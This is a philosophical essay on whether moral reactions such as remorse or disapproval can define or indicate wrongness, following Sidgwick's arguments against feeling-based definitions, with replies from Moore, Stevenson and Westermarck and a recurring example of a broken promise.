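# Whether human moral reactions such as disapproval or remorse can serve as a criterion of wrongness

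## What it means to judge acts by the reactions they cause

A reaction-based criterion of wrongness counts an act as wrong if and only if certain people would have a certain reaction to it under certain conditions. The reaction might be the remorse of the person who acted or the disapproval of an onlooker. The modern idea comes from eighteenth-century Britain, where the Earl of Shaftesbury, Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith explained moral approval and blame by feeling rather than by reason alone. Philosophers who follow them are called sentimentalists. AI developers also use the idea, for the quite different purpose of training their systems, when they pay people to judge what the systems produce.

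Someone can break a promise without being found out. For example, Ruth's neighbour has to go into hospital for a month, and she promises him to sit with his father on Sunday afternoons. The father has lost his memory and cannot tell anyone who has come. Ruth goes once and spends the other Sundays at home. The neighbour returns, finds his father in good health and thanks her warmly.

Most people would say that Ruth did something wrong, but it is hard to find a reaction that shows it. The father has none, the neighbour is grateful, and everyone else knows nothing about it. That leaves Ruth, who may feel remorse on the fourth Sunday or nothing at all. If wrongness consisted in the reactions an act actually provokes, whether she acted wrongly would depend on her temperament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) quickly dismisses that view on the grounds that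 nobody holds it, since it entails that an undetected murder is not wrong. Serious proposals therefore concern the reaction people *would* have, and their defenders have to specify which people, which reaction and what circumstances.

### Three blanks to fill

The general form of such a proposal is this:

> An act x is wrong if and only if subjects S would have reaction R to x in conditions C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* sets out nearly the same schema for moral properties in general, and warns that most ways of filling it in are absurd. Its example is a rule that makes an act's wrongness depend on whether J. Edgar Hoover would snicker at it just after getting out of bed. Philosophers call a property response-dependent when it consists in a disposition to produce some response in suitable subjects under suitable conditions. Being disgusting is plausibly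 such a property and being square is not, and philosophers disagree about which of the two wrongness resembles.

Five ways of filling the blanks give five theories, and they do not agree about Ruth.

| Whose reaction (S) | Which reaction (R) | In what conditions (C) | Verdict on Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | remorse | as she is today | Wrong only if her conscience happens to trouble her |
| Whoever is judging | disapproval | on learning what she did | Wrong for one judge, innocent for another |
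| Members of Ruth's society | disapproval | on learning what she did | Wrong where people take promises seriously |
| Any spectator | disapproval | with full information and no partiality | Wrong if all such spectators would disapprove |
| A virtuous person | disapproval | in ideal circumstances | Probably wrong, but someone must first say who is virtuous |

Once a group has been chosen for S, one must still decide how many of its members must react. In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) counts an act as wrong if every being of the chosen sort would disapprove of it when considering it in the chosen conditions. If some would disapprove and others approve, the act is neither permissible nor impermissible, which he thinks is tolerable as long as such cases are few. The philosopher Jesse Prinz requires only one observer, so an act is wrong if someone is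 disposed to disapprove of it and right if someone is disposed to approve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes almost everything both right and wrong, including female genital cutting.

Choosing R is harder than it looks. Blame may not be a single emotion. According to Prinz, people feel disgust at a violation of the natural order if someone else committed it, and shame if they committed it themselves. Crispin Wright would make R a judgment instead of a feeling because, he argues, the relevant feelings already depend on concepts (someone with no concept of the funny cannot be amused). Against this, David Lewis worries that if valuing something were only believing something about it, nothing in the concept would explain why valuing is a favourable attitude (the supplement on response-dependence also reports this worry).

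One could cheat by defining C as whatever conditions make the subjects get the answer right, and the schema would then hold of anything. Vallentyne shows this with squareness. A thing is square if and only if perfect squareness-detectors would perceive it as square, but nobody concludes from this that squareness depends on anyone's perceptions. In the same way, it is true but useless to say that Ruth's act is wrong if and only if she would feel remorse in conditions where her conscience is infallible. Vallentyne suggests admitting only subjects who actually exist, perhaps only human beings, which blocks the trick for squareness.

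### Meaning, ground, evidence and proxy

Someone who appeals to reactions in judging Ruth may be making any of four claims, and much confusion comes from defending one with arguments for another.

The *meaning claim* is about the word "wrong". In its simplest form, "Ruth acted wrongly" means "I disapprove of what Ruth did", following the example about stealing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. If one person said that Ruth acted wrongly and another denied it, they would not contradict each other, since each would be truthfully reporting their own state of mind. A. J. Ayer held a similar-sounding but different view. He thought that "stealing is wrong" expresses a feeling, much as a tone of horror does, without reporting anything, so the sentence is neither true nor false. If Ayer was right, there is no fact about whether Ruth acted wrongly for a criterion to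 settle.

More careful versions of the meaning claim replace the speaker with an informed and impartial spectator, which restores the disagreement. G. E. Moore's open question still applies to them. A person can grant that every such spectator would disapprove of Ruth and still ask, without seeming to talk nonsense, whether she did wrong. One standard reply is to keep the theory but drop its claim about meaning, since two expressions can pick out the same property without meaning the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do.

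The remaining claim is the *ground claim*, that Ruth's act is wrong because it would meet with disapproval. Her empty Sundays still matter on this view. Response-dependence theorists distinguish the property of being wrong from the features that make an act wrong, so they can agree that Ruth's act was wrong because she gave her word and stayed at home. They hold that these features count against her because the relevant spectators would disapprove of an act that had them.

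On the more modest *evidence claim*, Ruth's twinge on the fourth Sunday gives her a reason to think she has done wrong, just as a sensation of heat gives her a reason to think the stove is on. *Moral sentimentalism* (Gert, 2015) describes a family of theories built on this comparison, in which sentiments detect properties that exist independently of them. Detectors can fail, and a lack of response is evidence only if the detector was in a position to respond. The neighbour's gratitude is not evidence that Ruth kept her promise, because he was in hospital.

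The last claim, the *proxy claim*, is that reactions are a convenient substitute for wrongness. Suppose that the hospital organises volunteers like Ruth for hundreds of families and counts complaints because it cannot observe the volunteers on Sundays. The organisers can do this without any view about what wrongness is, as long as they expect complaints and broken promises to go together often enough for their purposes. By this count, Ruth's month is a good one. Unlike evidence, which leaves the original question open for further inquiry, a proxy replaces that question. A volunteer who understood the arrangement would have more reason to avoid complaints than to turn up.

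An AI developer may use the disapproval of raters, people who compare or score a system's outputs for training or evaluation, to decide which outputs count as harmful. This raises the same question of whether a low score makes an output harmful, is evidence that it is harmful, or only stands in for a better measure.

A person can accept almost any combination of the four claims and reject the rest. A philosopher may, for example, trust remorse as evidence of wrongness but deny that it makes anything wrong. The 2021 revision of the entry on moral sentimentalism similarly treats sentimentalist views of moral judgment, moral facts and moral knowledge as logically independent.

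### The Euthyphro question

An "if and only if" establishes that two things go together but leaves open which explains the other. Plato's *Euthyphro* (in the translation on Perseus) raises this question about holiness and the gods' love. Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder, proposes that the holy is whatever is dear to the gods. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel. They would hardly quarrel over numbers, sizes or weights, which arithmetic, measuring and weighing can settle, so they must quarrel over right and wrong. The same act will then be dear to some gods and hateful to others. Euthyphro changes his definition to what *all* the gods love. Socrates accepts that the gods might agree, and asks whether they love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

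Euthyphro says that the gods love the holy because it is holy, which contradicts his definition of the holy as what is dear to the gods. A thing is dear to the gods because they love it, just as a thing is a carried thing because someone carries it. If the gods love the holy because it is already holy, then being holy cannot be the same as being dear to them. Euthyphro has identified a fact about holy things, that the gods love them, but he hasn't explained what makes them holy.

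The secular version replaces the gods with people. Do we disapprove of what Ruth did because it was wrong, or was it wrong because we disapprove of it, or would disapprove if we knew about it?

We can test an answer by holding the act fixed and changing the reactions. For example, we can ask whether Ruth's conduct would become innocent if a generation grew up thinking nothing of broken promises. The Stanford entry, following C. D. Broad, describes people who come to approve of slavery, and says it is more natural to conclude that the people have become worse rather than that slavery has become right. *Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* extends the worry to possible worlds where people's emotions differ so much from ours that, if reactions determined right and wrong, morality would require kicking dogs.

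A defender of the ground claim can answer by counting only the reactions people are disposed to have now. An act is then wrong, whenever and wherever it happens, if people as they now are would disapprove of it, so no future change in attitudes could excuse slavery. Vallentyne calls such accounts rigid and argues that rigidity undermines the ground claim. Suppose that people as they now are disapprove of exactly those acts that fail to maximise happiness. Whether an act is wrong then depends only on its effect on happiness, and the reactions merely identify that feature. Similarly, the phrase "the clear stuff in our rivers" can identify H2O, although H2O would be the same substance if no river contained it. On this reading, people disapprove of an act because of what it already is, which is Euthyphro's own answer. Vallentyne openly assumes that two properties are the same if nothing could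 have one without the other, and a defender of the ground claim could reject that assumption.

The Euthyphro question returns when we try to describe S. If the subjects are good or virtuous people, the theory presupposes the moral truths it was supposed to explain. If they need only be informed, calm and impartial, nothing guarantees that they will disapprove of the right things. Russ Shafer-Landau raises this second difficulty, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument. Michael Huemer adds that an observer who has no moral reason for approving of something approves arbitrarily, but this doesn't seem to follow. The spectator's reason for disapproving of Ruth is that she gave her word and stayed at home, even if this fact becomes a moral reason only through the disapproval. It is harder to explain why Ruth should care what an imaginary person would think of her. Richard Joyce compares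 the case to the belief that drunken Vikings would mock what one is doing, which a perfectly rational person might disregard.

### Which reactions already contain a judgment

Remorse is pain at a past act of one's own that one feels was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* identifies two components in both remorse and guilt: a bad feeling, and the belief that one has done wrong and is responsible for it. Regret has the feeling without the belief. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain, but may justifiably think that she did nothing wrong. People also regret things they had no part in, such as a fire at a neighbour's house. Regret and remorse can each be mild or severe, so the strength of the feeling does not distinguish them. W. D. Ross held that anyone who breaks a minor promise in order to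 help a person in need still owes some amends. If Ruth had missed one Sunday because she was driving an injured child to a doctor, she would therefore have owed her neighbour amends, but she would have had reason to feel only regret, not remorse.

Guilt is more disputed. When Darin Strauss was eighteen, he hit and killed a classmate who had swerved her bicycle across two lanes into the path of his car. The police found him not at fault and he did not blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades. In *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, Zhao uses this and similar cases to argue against the usual view that guilt includes the thought that one has done wrong. He proposes that guilt requires only a sense that part of oneself is involved in something bad. Defenders of the usual view can reply that an emotion may make an act seem wrong to someone who no longer believes it is. For example, a man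 who has left an Orthodox Jewish upbringing may feel guilty about eating a pork sandwich. Zhao argues that this reply does not explain Strauss's guilt. If he is right, guilt on its own is a poor sign of wrongdoing.

The connection can also fail in the other direction. In *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, Hooker discusses a definition of wrongness in terms of appropriate guilt, resentment and indignation. He notes that prominent act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its results, deny that wrong acts and appropriate guilt must go together.

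Shame is usually about the person more than the deed. Miceli and Castelfranchi's *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* connects shame with a sense of inadequacy, and guilt with a sense of having been harmful. Ruth could be ashamed of being too lazy to cross the road without ever asking herself whether she had wronged anybody. In *Shame, Guilt, and the “Morality System”*, Harcourt (2023) agrees that the two emotions are distinct but thinks philosophers have exaggerated such contrasts.

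Disapproval is a negative moral attitude towards an act, whoever did it, and in ordinary use the word includes the judgment that something was wrong. Hume tried to identify the moral sentiments by their cause rather than by that judgment, as the feelings that arise when one considers a character in general, without reference to one's own interest. Dislike contains no moral judgment, since people dislike, and get angry at, many things they do not think wrong.

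So remorse and disapproval contain the judgment that an act was wrong. Guilt does too, on the usual account, but regret, dislike and most shame do not. The differences between these reactions may be shallower than their names suggest, as *Cousins of Regret* argues, but they still cause trouble for anyone choosing an R. If R is remorse, the criterion is just that Ruth's act was wrong if she would feel that it was wrong. Choosing regret instead would make the medic's amputation count as wrong too.

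Because of this circularity, moral reactions can't be used to explain "wrong" to a person who lacks the concept. John McDowell and David Wiggins accept the circularity and hold that the moral property and the reaction it merits have to be explained together. The circularity is less of a problem for the claim that reactions are evidence of wrongness. Ruth's remorse reflects her own opinion of what she did, and that opinion is as reliable as her knowledge of the facts and her moral training make it.

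## Sidgwick on remorse as the mark of wrong acts

The definition of wrong acts as those that cause remorse in the people who do them is attributed to Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900). Sidgwick was a Cambridge philosopher who wrote the most careful nineteenth-century study of utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever produces the most happiness overall. The definition seems odd, because remorse depends on the agent's own opinion of the act. Its source is untraced, so its date, wording and attribution are uncertain.

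In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) clearly rejects any such definition. He argues that the meaning of "ought" and "right" cannot consist in anybody's feelings, or in the penalties that other people's feelings lead to. He first published the book in 1874, entirely rewrote the chapter containing these arguments for the second edition of 1877, and altered it again for the sixth, which he did not live to finish. If he ever held the remorse definition, he later worked out most of the objections to it himself.

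Like other serious proposals, the definition is best read as being about the reaction a person would have:

> An act is wrong if and only if the person who did it would feel remorse on thinking it over.

The condition allows for Ruth being busy or distracted on the fourth Sunday, but it still relies on the conscience she actually has.

### What the definition would offer a utilitarian

Some utilitarians also believe in a moral sense, a capacity to feel pleasure or pain at the moral character of acts. They have two standards to reconcile. To apply the happiness standard, Ruth has to add up how her empty Sundays affected everyone's happiness, whereas to use her moral sense she only has to notice how she feels about them. If the total effect is good but she still feels terrible, it is unclear which standard she should follow.

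The remorse definition would let utilitarians include the moral sense in their calculations, since remorse is a pain and they already count pains. "Wrong" would then refer to a familiar psychological effect of certain acts, and nobody would need to suppose that the moral sense perceives some further quality in them. The definition would also explain why people care about not doing wrong, since remorse would make them suffer.

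John Stuart Mill had given remorse a similar but smaller role. In *Utilitarianism*, he asked where a moral standard gets its binding force, and answered that the ultimate sanction of any morality is a feeling in a person's own mind, a pain that comes with violating duty. Harrison remarks in *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism* that readers could easily take this passage for Sidgwick's. But Mill used the pain to explain what moves people to do their duty, and relied on the happiness standard to determine what their duty was. The remorse definition uses the pain both to explain motivation and to determine duty.

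Remorse can do both jobs only if people feel it about acts that are in fact wrong. Later in the *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick recalls a period when English moralists expected ordinary morality to agree with the general good. Richard Cumberland, replying to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, argued that the accepted moral rules promote the common good of all rational beings, and he never considered whether any of them needed improving. The Earl of Shaftesbury supposed that the moral sense is always pleased by the balance of affections that tends to the good of the whole. If he was right, and if people are also pained by whatever harms the whole, then the acts people feel remorse for are the same ones that are wrong by the happiness standard.

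Mill also offered an explanation of why moral feelings seem so unlike a calculation of benefits. *The Happiness Philosophers*, Bart Schultz's history of the utilitarians, quotes his account of justice. Everyone needs security, Mill argued, because without it nobody can count on keeping any other good beyond the present moment. He thought the feelings attached to this need are so much stronger than those about ordinary usefulness that the difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, and "ought" grows into "must". A utilitarian can say the same about Ruth. Her neighbour had to be able to rely on her while he was in hospital, which would explain why breaking her word hurts in a way that wasting a Sunday does not.

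The remorse definition conflicts with utilitarianism when an act increases happiness overall but leaves the agent remorseful. Suppose someone breaks a promise to spare strangers ten units of suffering, and she will feel two units of remorse. The utilitarian recommends the act because its net benefit is eight units, but by the remorse definition it is wrong. If she takes a pill that prevents the remorse, the net benefit rises to ten and the act is no longer wrong by that definition, although she has broken the same promise for the same reason. A utilitarian might welcome the pill in her case, but the remorse definition also implies that a poisoner who took it would have done nothing wrong.

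The remorse definition creates another problem for utilitarians, which follows from Sidgwick's footnote about Jeremy Bentham. Bentham's fundamental principle was that the greatest happiness is the right end of human action, but in places he wrote as if "right" meant "conducive to the general happiness". With that meaning, the principle means only that aiming at general happiness is a good way to get it, which, as Sidgwick points out, can hardly be the foundation of a moral system. A utilitarian who adopts the remorse definition is in a worse position. "It is wrong to cause needless misery" would now mean that people who cause needless misery feel remorse when they think it over. That is a generalisation about human psychology with plenty of exceptions, and believing it is not enough to make someone a utilitarian.

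Sidgwick reconciled conscience with utilitarianism in another way. In the preface to his second edition, he agreed with the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler that people have an obligation to obey conscience, and that conscience is essentially a function of reason. He then asked which of its precepts people can see to be ultimately reasonable. He reported that the answer supplied the rational basis he had long missed in Bentham. He could therefore keep conscience without using remorse to measure wrongness.

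### Two speakers who are both right

On the simplest theory that Sidgwick attacks, "Truth ought to be spoken" means that the idea of truth-speaking excites approval in the speaker. Sidgwick replies that someone who disapproved would then be entitled to say "Truth ought not to be spoken", and the result would be "two coexistent facts stated in two mutually contradictory propositions". Both speakers would be describing their own feelings correctly, so both statements would be true even though they contradict each other.

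He thought this so obvious that no one could really mean to deny it. He supposed that a defender of the theory must mean something weaker, that the feeling is all the speaker has good grounds to assert. People do retreat in this way on some subjects. If someone says that the air is sweet and another person disagrees, he will probably fall back on saying that he likes it. Sidgwick found that he could not do the same with a moral judgment without giving it up.

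G. E. Moore, who had been Sidgwick's student, developed the contradiction argument in *Ethics* (1912). He drew two conclusions from the theory that moral judgments are about the speaker's own feelings. The first is that the same act can be both right and wrong. If Anna approves of what Ruth did and Ben disapproves, then Anna's judgment that it was right and Ben's judgment that it was wrong are both true. The second is that Anna and Ben have no difference of opinion, any more than two people do when one likes sugar and the other does not.

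Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher who thought that moral language mainly expresses attitudes, found a gap in the first of these arguments in 1942. If "wrong" means "disapproved of by me", its reference depends on the speaker, as that of "I" does. Anna can truly say "I am hungry" and Ben can truly say "I am not hungry" without anyone being both. Similarly, if Anna disapproves of an act, a consistent subjectivist will agree that "It is wrong" is true when she says it, but he will not say it himself unless he disapproves too. No speaker therefore has to call the act both right and wrong.

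The lack of any disagreement is harder to explain away. Stevenson answered that Anna and Ben disagree in attitude. They want different things, like two people choosing between the cinema and a concert, and each may try to change the other's mind. Moore was impressed, and admitted in his reply that he was inclined to accept this answer but also inclined not to. But Stevenson explained the quarrel by what Anna and Ben want. If their sentences are only reports about themselves, neither sentence denies the other. Moore's argument therefore defeats the theory that moral judgments report the speaker's feelings, but leaves open whether they do something other than report.

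Much of this does not apply to remorse, because the remorse definition concerns the feelings of the person who acted. Suppose Anna says Ruth did wrong and Ben says she did not. On this definition, they disagree about whether Ruth would feel remorse on thinking it over, so they contradict each other and at most one of them is right.

However, they now seem to be arguing about the wrong thing. They could settle the matter by asking Ruth how she feels or, if they doubted her answer, by having a psychologist observe her. If Ruth were completely untroubled, Anna would have to withdraw her accusation, whereas most people in Anna's position would keep it and add that Ruth was callous.

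A version of the contradiction does return when two people act together. Suppose Ruth and her sister had made the promise together and jointly decided to stay at home, and that Ruth would feel remorse but her sister would not. The definition then gives two answers to whether their decision was wrong. Its defender can say that there were two acts, one by each sister, and that only Ruth's was wrong. This is consistent, but it means that the sisters gave the same promise to the same man, broke it for the same reason, and differ in guilt only because they differ in temperament. The definition survives the contradiction argument, but only if its defender accepts a consequence that few people who want a criterion of wrongness could accept.

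### What happens to the feeling when the belief goes

Sidgwick's next argument is about the feeling of moral approval. In his experience, this feeling is "inseparably bound up with the conviction" that the conduct really is right, and that anyone who disapproves of it is mistaken. He claims that when the conviction disappears, the feeling turns into a different one rather than disappearing too.

Sidgwick gives the example of a man who habitually cares about telling the truth. An argument convinces the man that speaking the truth would be wrong in the peculiar circumstances he now faces. He will probably still feel some repugnance at lying, but Sidgwick thinks it will be "quite different in kind and degree" from the feeling that used to keep him honest. Sidgwick suggests calling the old feeling moral and the new one quasi-moral.

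In the example, only the man's belief about the act changes, while the act and his upbringing stay the same. If moral feeling were only a liking for one kind of conduct and an aversion to another, changing the belief should not change the kind of feeling he has. It does, so the belief must be part of what makes the feeling a moral one.

Sidgwick can be criticised for relying on introspection, since he openly and repeatedly appeals to his own experience. Another person might feel exactly the same after telling the justified lie as after telling an unjustified one. The case of Darin Strauss gives some reason to expect this. He hit and killed a cyclist through no fault of his own, and felt guilty for decades without blaming himself. Anyone who claims that his feeling differed in quality from "real" guilt would have to show that he could tell the two apart. But Sidgwick's argument does not depend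 on his claim that the two lies feel different afterwards. Even if they feel the same, the man who lied for good reasons does not believe he did wrong, and people who use the word "remorse" carefully will not apply it to him.

This is what makes the remorse definition circular. It explains a wrong act as one for which the agent would feel remorse, and remorse already includes the belief that the act was wrong. Spelling out that belief gives:

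> An act is wrong if and only if the person who did it would, after thinking it over, be pained by it and believe it was wrong.

The word "wrong" now appears on both sides of the definition. Someone who did not know what it meant could try replacing it on the right with the whole definition. Ruth would then be pained by her act and believe that she would be pained by it and believe that she would be pained by it, and so on. However often one repeats the substitution, it never yields a belief about the old man, the promise or the four Sundays, which are what Ruth's remorse is supposed to be about.

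One might hope that the formula could still work as a test, even if it fails to explain the word. A little logic shows why this is unlikely. Write W for "Ruth's act was wrong", B for "on thinking it over, Ruth would believe that W", and P for "on thinking it over, Ruth would be pained by her act". The definition is then

> W if and only if (P and B).

Suppose that Ruth is conscientious, in the modest sense that she is always pained when she believes she has done wrong. So if B is true, P is true too, and the formula shrinks to

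> W if and only if B.

On this definition, whatever Ruth would conclude about whether her act was wrong would be correct simply because she had reached that conclusion. If she tries on the fourth Sunday to work out whether she has done wrong, she cannot use the definition, because she would have to know her conclusion before reaching it. People who are unsure whether they have acted wrongly usually think they could reach the wrong conclusion.

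The result is worse in another way if Ruth is not conscientious, because she may fully believe that she did wrong and feel nothing. P is then false, so W is false, and the definition makes her otherwise correct belief a mistake just because she lacks the feeling.

Remorse presupposes an idea of wrongness if it includes the belief that one acted wrongly. A defender of the definition could drop the belief and keep only the pain, which one can identify without knowing what "wrong" means. But "remorse" would then include feelings that have little to do with wrongdoing. Sidgwick's honest man is a counterexample, because he feels repugnance at having lied even though he now believes that lying was the right thing to do. If any pain at one's past conduct were enough to make it wrong, his lie would be wrong simply because he was brought up to dislike lying, and no argument about the circumstances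 could change this unless it also cured the dislike.

This objection defeats remorse as a definition of the word "wrong", but it does not defeat every theory that connects wrongness with remorse. A philosopher may accept the circularity and say that an act is wrong when it *merits* remorse, whether or not the agent would feel any. Ruth can then be mistaken about whether she acted wrongly, either by feeling remorse that her act does not merit or by failing to feel remorse that it does. But the question is now what merits remorse rather than what Ruth would feel, and the answer will have to mention the promise.

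### Standing alone against mankind

Someone who admits that approval is more than a private liking might say that it also involves sympathy with other people's feelings. On this theory, Ben's disapproval of Ruth is his own aversion to what she did, combined with a sympathetic awareness that others feel a similar aversion. This awareness would explain why moral disapproval seems weightier than distaste for a food.

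Sidgwick grants that sympathy normally accompanies moral emotion, and that moral emotion is much harder to sustain without it. He attributes this partly to the fact that people's confidence in their moral beliefs depends heavily on the agreement of those around them. But sometimes an argument leads a person to a moral belief opposed both to his own habits of feeling and to the sentiments of his society. His moral feeling then conflicts with the sympathies it was supposed to contain. Sidgwick extends the case to a person who imagines the whole human race against him, like Athanasius, the fourth-century bishop exiled several times for his view of the Trinity. As long as the person's conviction of duty is firm, his moral emotion remains distinct from the sympathies opposed to it.

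Sidgwick had once acted on such a conviction himself, though he faced less opposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, he resigned his Cambridge fellowship in 1869 because fellows had to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine, and he could no longer do so in good conscience. His resignation helped inspire the successful campaign against such requirements.

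The argument refutes a definition of "wrong" as "what people in general dislike", at least for anyone who can imagine being a sane dissenter. It proves less about the origin of moral feeling, since a dissenter may have learned his principles from the same society whose conclusions he rejects. It does not count against the remorse definition. A lone dissenter who gave in to the majority would feel remorse for giving in, so by that definition he would have done wrong, as Sidgwick wants. Remorse fits this case better than public disapproval does, because it can follow a person's own convictions when everyone else disagrees with them.

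Remorse can also reflect very bad convictions, or continue to reflect old ones after the person has found better ones. In both cases it is misplaced, and Sidgwick's argument does not rule this out. A dissenter's firm conviction shows that his feeling is a moral one, but not that he is right.

### Why "ought" does not mean "will be punished"

Another theory connects feelings to obligation through penalties. On this account, "Ruth ought to keep her promise" means that she will suffer if she breaks it, because other people will dislike her for it and treat her accordingly. Unlike the earlier theories, this one treats feelings as causes of pain rather than as states of the person making the judgment.

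Sidgwick grants that the view that being obliged to do something means being liable to punishment for not doing it captures part of what people mean. "Obligation" suggests an analogy with the law, and a law that everyone breaks with impunity is hardly in force. But he thinks people distinguish legal rules from merely moral ones by holding that a person ought to be compelled to do some things and ought to do others without compulsion. When they say that someone is morally though not legally bound to do a thing, they don't just mean that he "will be punished by public opinion if he does not". They often say both that he is bound to do it and that public opinion will punish him if he doesn't, and they know that these are separate claims.

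Ruth had an obligation to visit the old man, even though nobody would find out if she didn't and so she faced no penalty. Sidgwick observes that there are many such duties, and adds that public opinion is notoriously fallible. One could try to repair the theory by saying that people *ought* to disapprove of Ruth, whether or not they will. Sidgwick replies that this new "ought" cannot mean that people who fail to disapprove of her will be punished. It must have some other meaning, and there was then no reason to deny that meaning to the first "ought".

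The same reply applies to Mill, who held that we do not call an act wrong unless we mean that the person ought to be punished for it, by law, by the opinion of others or by the reproaches of his own conscience. The last possibility comes close to the remorse definition but is considerably better, since Ruth's act would be wrong because her conscience ought to reproach her, even if it never does. But suppose "ought" here means that she would feel remorse for her lack of remorse. She may not feel that remorse either, and the defender would then have to appeal to remorse about its absence, and so on. At some point, the defender has to say that the reproach is simply due, and so has to use the notion of "ought" that remorse was meant to explain.

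Sidgwick recognises two senses of "ought". The narrow sense applies only to what a person can bring about by willing it. In the wider sense, a person can judge that they ought to feel as a better person would in their place, even if no effort would produce the feeling. "Ruth ought to feel remorse" uses the wider sense. It compares Ruth with a better person, so we cannot use it to determine what makes that person better.

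The word "dishonoured" is similarly ambiguous. People who say that a cowardly act has dishonoured a man may mean that he has incurred contempt, that he has deserved it, or both. If a man refuses a duel on religious grounds and his circle shuts him out, he has incurred contempt without deserving it. Some will say that he has acted rightly and been dishonoured, and others that a virtuous act cannot bring real dishonour. People who propose to define wrong acts by remorse benefit from a similar ambiguity. "An act to be sorry for" can mean one that you will be sorry for or one that you should be sorry for. The first meaning describes a plain psychological fact and the second gives plausible verdicts, but neither meaning does both.

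Sidgwick thought the theory of penalties was harder to answer when God imposes them. Divine punishment, as Christians commonly conceive it, reaches secret acts and fits each offence, so Ruth would not escape. But he points out that people without this belief still have moral convictions, and that those who have it do not treat "I ought to do this" as the same thought as "God will punish me if I do not", because the first is an important part of their reason for believing the second. He adds that when they call God just for punishing sinners, they mean that it is right for him to do so, though he faces no penalty himself.

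The point about reasons largely applies to remorse too. Like a divine penalty, remorse can follow acts that nobody sees. Before the first Sunday she stayed at home, Ruth might have thought, "I shall feel awful about this afterwards". If asked why, she would have said that she had promised. She would have expected remorse because she already thought it wrong to stay at home. Defining the wrongness as the expected remorse reverses the order of her reasoning. It also implies that she could make her conduct innocent by learning not to mind, which seems odd for a moral theory.

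Sidgwick concludes by elimination that the notion behind "ought" and "right" is "too elementary to admit of any formal definition", and that one can clarify it only by distinguishing it from related notions. This conclusion is less secure than the arguments for it, because he has shown only that several definitions fail, and a better one might turn up. Sidgwick also admits that there is nothing more to say to a person who examines his own mind carefully and finds no notion of unconditional obligation in it. But he thinks that many who report this are only denying that acts can be obligatory regardless of their consequences.

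### Westermarck's reply

Edvard Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and anthropologist, agreed that people make moral judgments as if they were objectively true, but held that people are mistaken to do so. In *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–1908), he derived all such judgments from two emotions, moral disapproval and moral approval. He classed disapproval with anger and revenge, as a hostile attitude towards someone who causes pain, and approval with gratitude. They count as moral emotions because they are disinterested, at least apparently impartial, and somewhat general. For example, a woman whose coat has been stolen resents the thief, and she morally disapproves of him if her hostility does not depend on the coat being hers.

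On this theory, calling an act wrong means attributing to it a tendency to arouse such disapproval. A person can therefore call an act wrong while feeling little about it, just as one can call a joke funny without laughing. Westermarck thought that moral disapproval got its general character from custom. In early societies, the whole community felt indignation at breaches of custom, and individuals learned to experience their moral emotions as more than private. They came to treat an act's tendency to arouse an emotion as a quality of the act itself, an illusion made convincing by their neighbours' agreement.

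Westermarck accepted the conclusion of the contradiction argument, and he defended this position again in *Ethical Relativity* (1932). In his view, if Anna and Ben know all the facts about Ruth and their emotions still differ, there is no moral truth for either of them to be wrong about. He still saw a point in moral argument, because emotions depend on beliefs, and many moral disagreements come from ignorance or superstition. Anna may change her mind if she learns that the old man could not be left alone. But he expected some differences to remain however much people knew. People vary in how far their sympathy extends, for example to strangers or animals, and he saw no fact that would prove the wider sympathy correct.

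This reply shows that the contradiction argument relies on an assumption it does not prove. Sidgwick and Moore assumed that two people who make opposite moral judgments cannot both be right, and they showed that an account of those judgments in terms of each speaker's feelings conflicts with that assumption. People do seem to assume this when they argue, as Westermarck largely agreed, but they may be mistaken. Someone who finds Westermarck's view of the world credible can therefore give up the assumption and keep the account based on feelings.

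The circularity objection should trouble him more, but he has a defence against that too. He identifies the moral emotions by features such as their impartiality, without mentioning a prior belief that the act is wrong. Remorse would then be the same hostile emotion directed at oneself, provided one would feel it towards anyone who had done the same thing. This would avoid both horns of the dilemma about remorse, because it excludes a thief's annoyance at being caught without using the word "wrong".

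Sidgwick's honest man is a good test of whether this is enough. After telling his justified lie, he feels some repugnance at himself. The feeling is disinterested, since he gained nothing and fears nothing, and it may well be impartial and general, since he would feel a similar repugnance at anyone else's lie. By Westermarck's marks it seems to be moral disapproval, although the man is sure he did right. Westermarck could reasonably answer that the man also approves of the lie for what it achieved, and that his judgment expresses whichever emotion is stronger once he has thought about the whole case. But this answer makes the man's conviction depend on the strength of a feeling. Sidgwick described the fairly common case of someone who has been convinced by an argument but still has the old feeling.

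They also disagreed about what a history of moral ideas could show. Sidgwick did not doubt that the notion of "ought" had developed out of a lower mental life that contained no thought, but he denied that the earlier states must survive as ingredients in the later one. Chemists say that water contains hydrogen and oxygen because it weighs as much as the two gases together and because they can usually get the gases back. But nobody can weigh an idea or recover from it the feelings that preceded it. So even if every moral judgment had grown out of tribal anger, it would not follow that a moral judgment *is* a kind of anger, or is about anger. Moore made much the same point. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers the meaning of "wrong" from its history alone. Westermarck's history can still weaken confidence in moral judgments by explaining why people would make them whether or not any were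 true. Sidgwick expressly left that question for a later part of his book.

Westermarck's theory is probably the most consistent way of connecting wrongness with actual human emotions, but defenders of a *criterion* cannot accept it, because they want to find out which acts are wrong. Westermarck offers to tell them only which acts arouse disapproval in whom, and he denies that there is anything else to find out.

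### What remorse can still show

Most of these arguments still allow remorse to be evidence of wrongdoing, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection without defining it. Remorse includes the belief that one has done wrong, which ruins the definition but also makes remorse informative. It reveals what a person really thinks of her own conduct, and this sometimes differs from what she has been telling other people or herself. If Ruth has spent a month assuring herself that the old man cannot tell one visitor from another, and she still feels remorse about the fourth Sunday, she has reason to reconsider her excuse.

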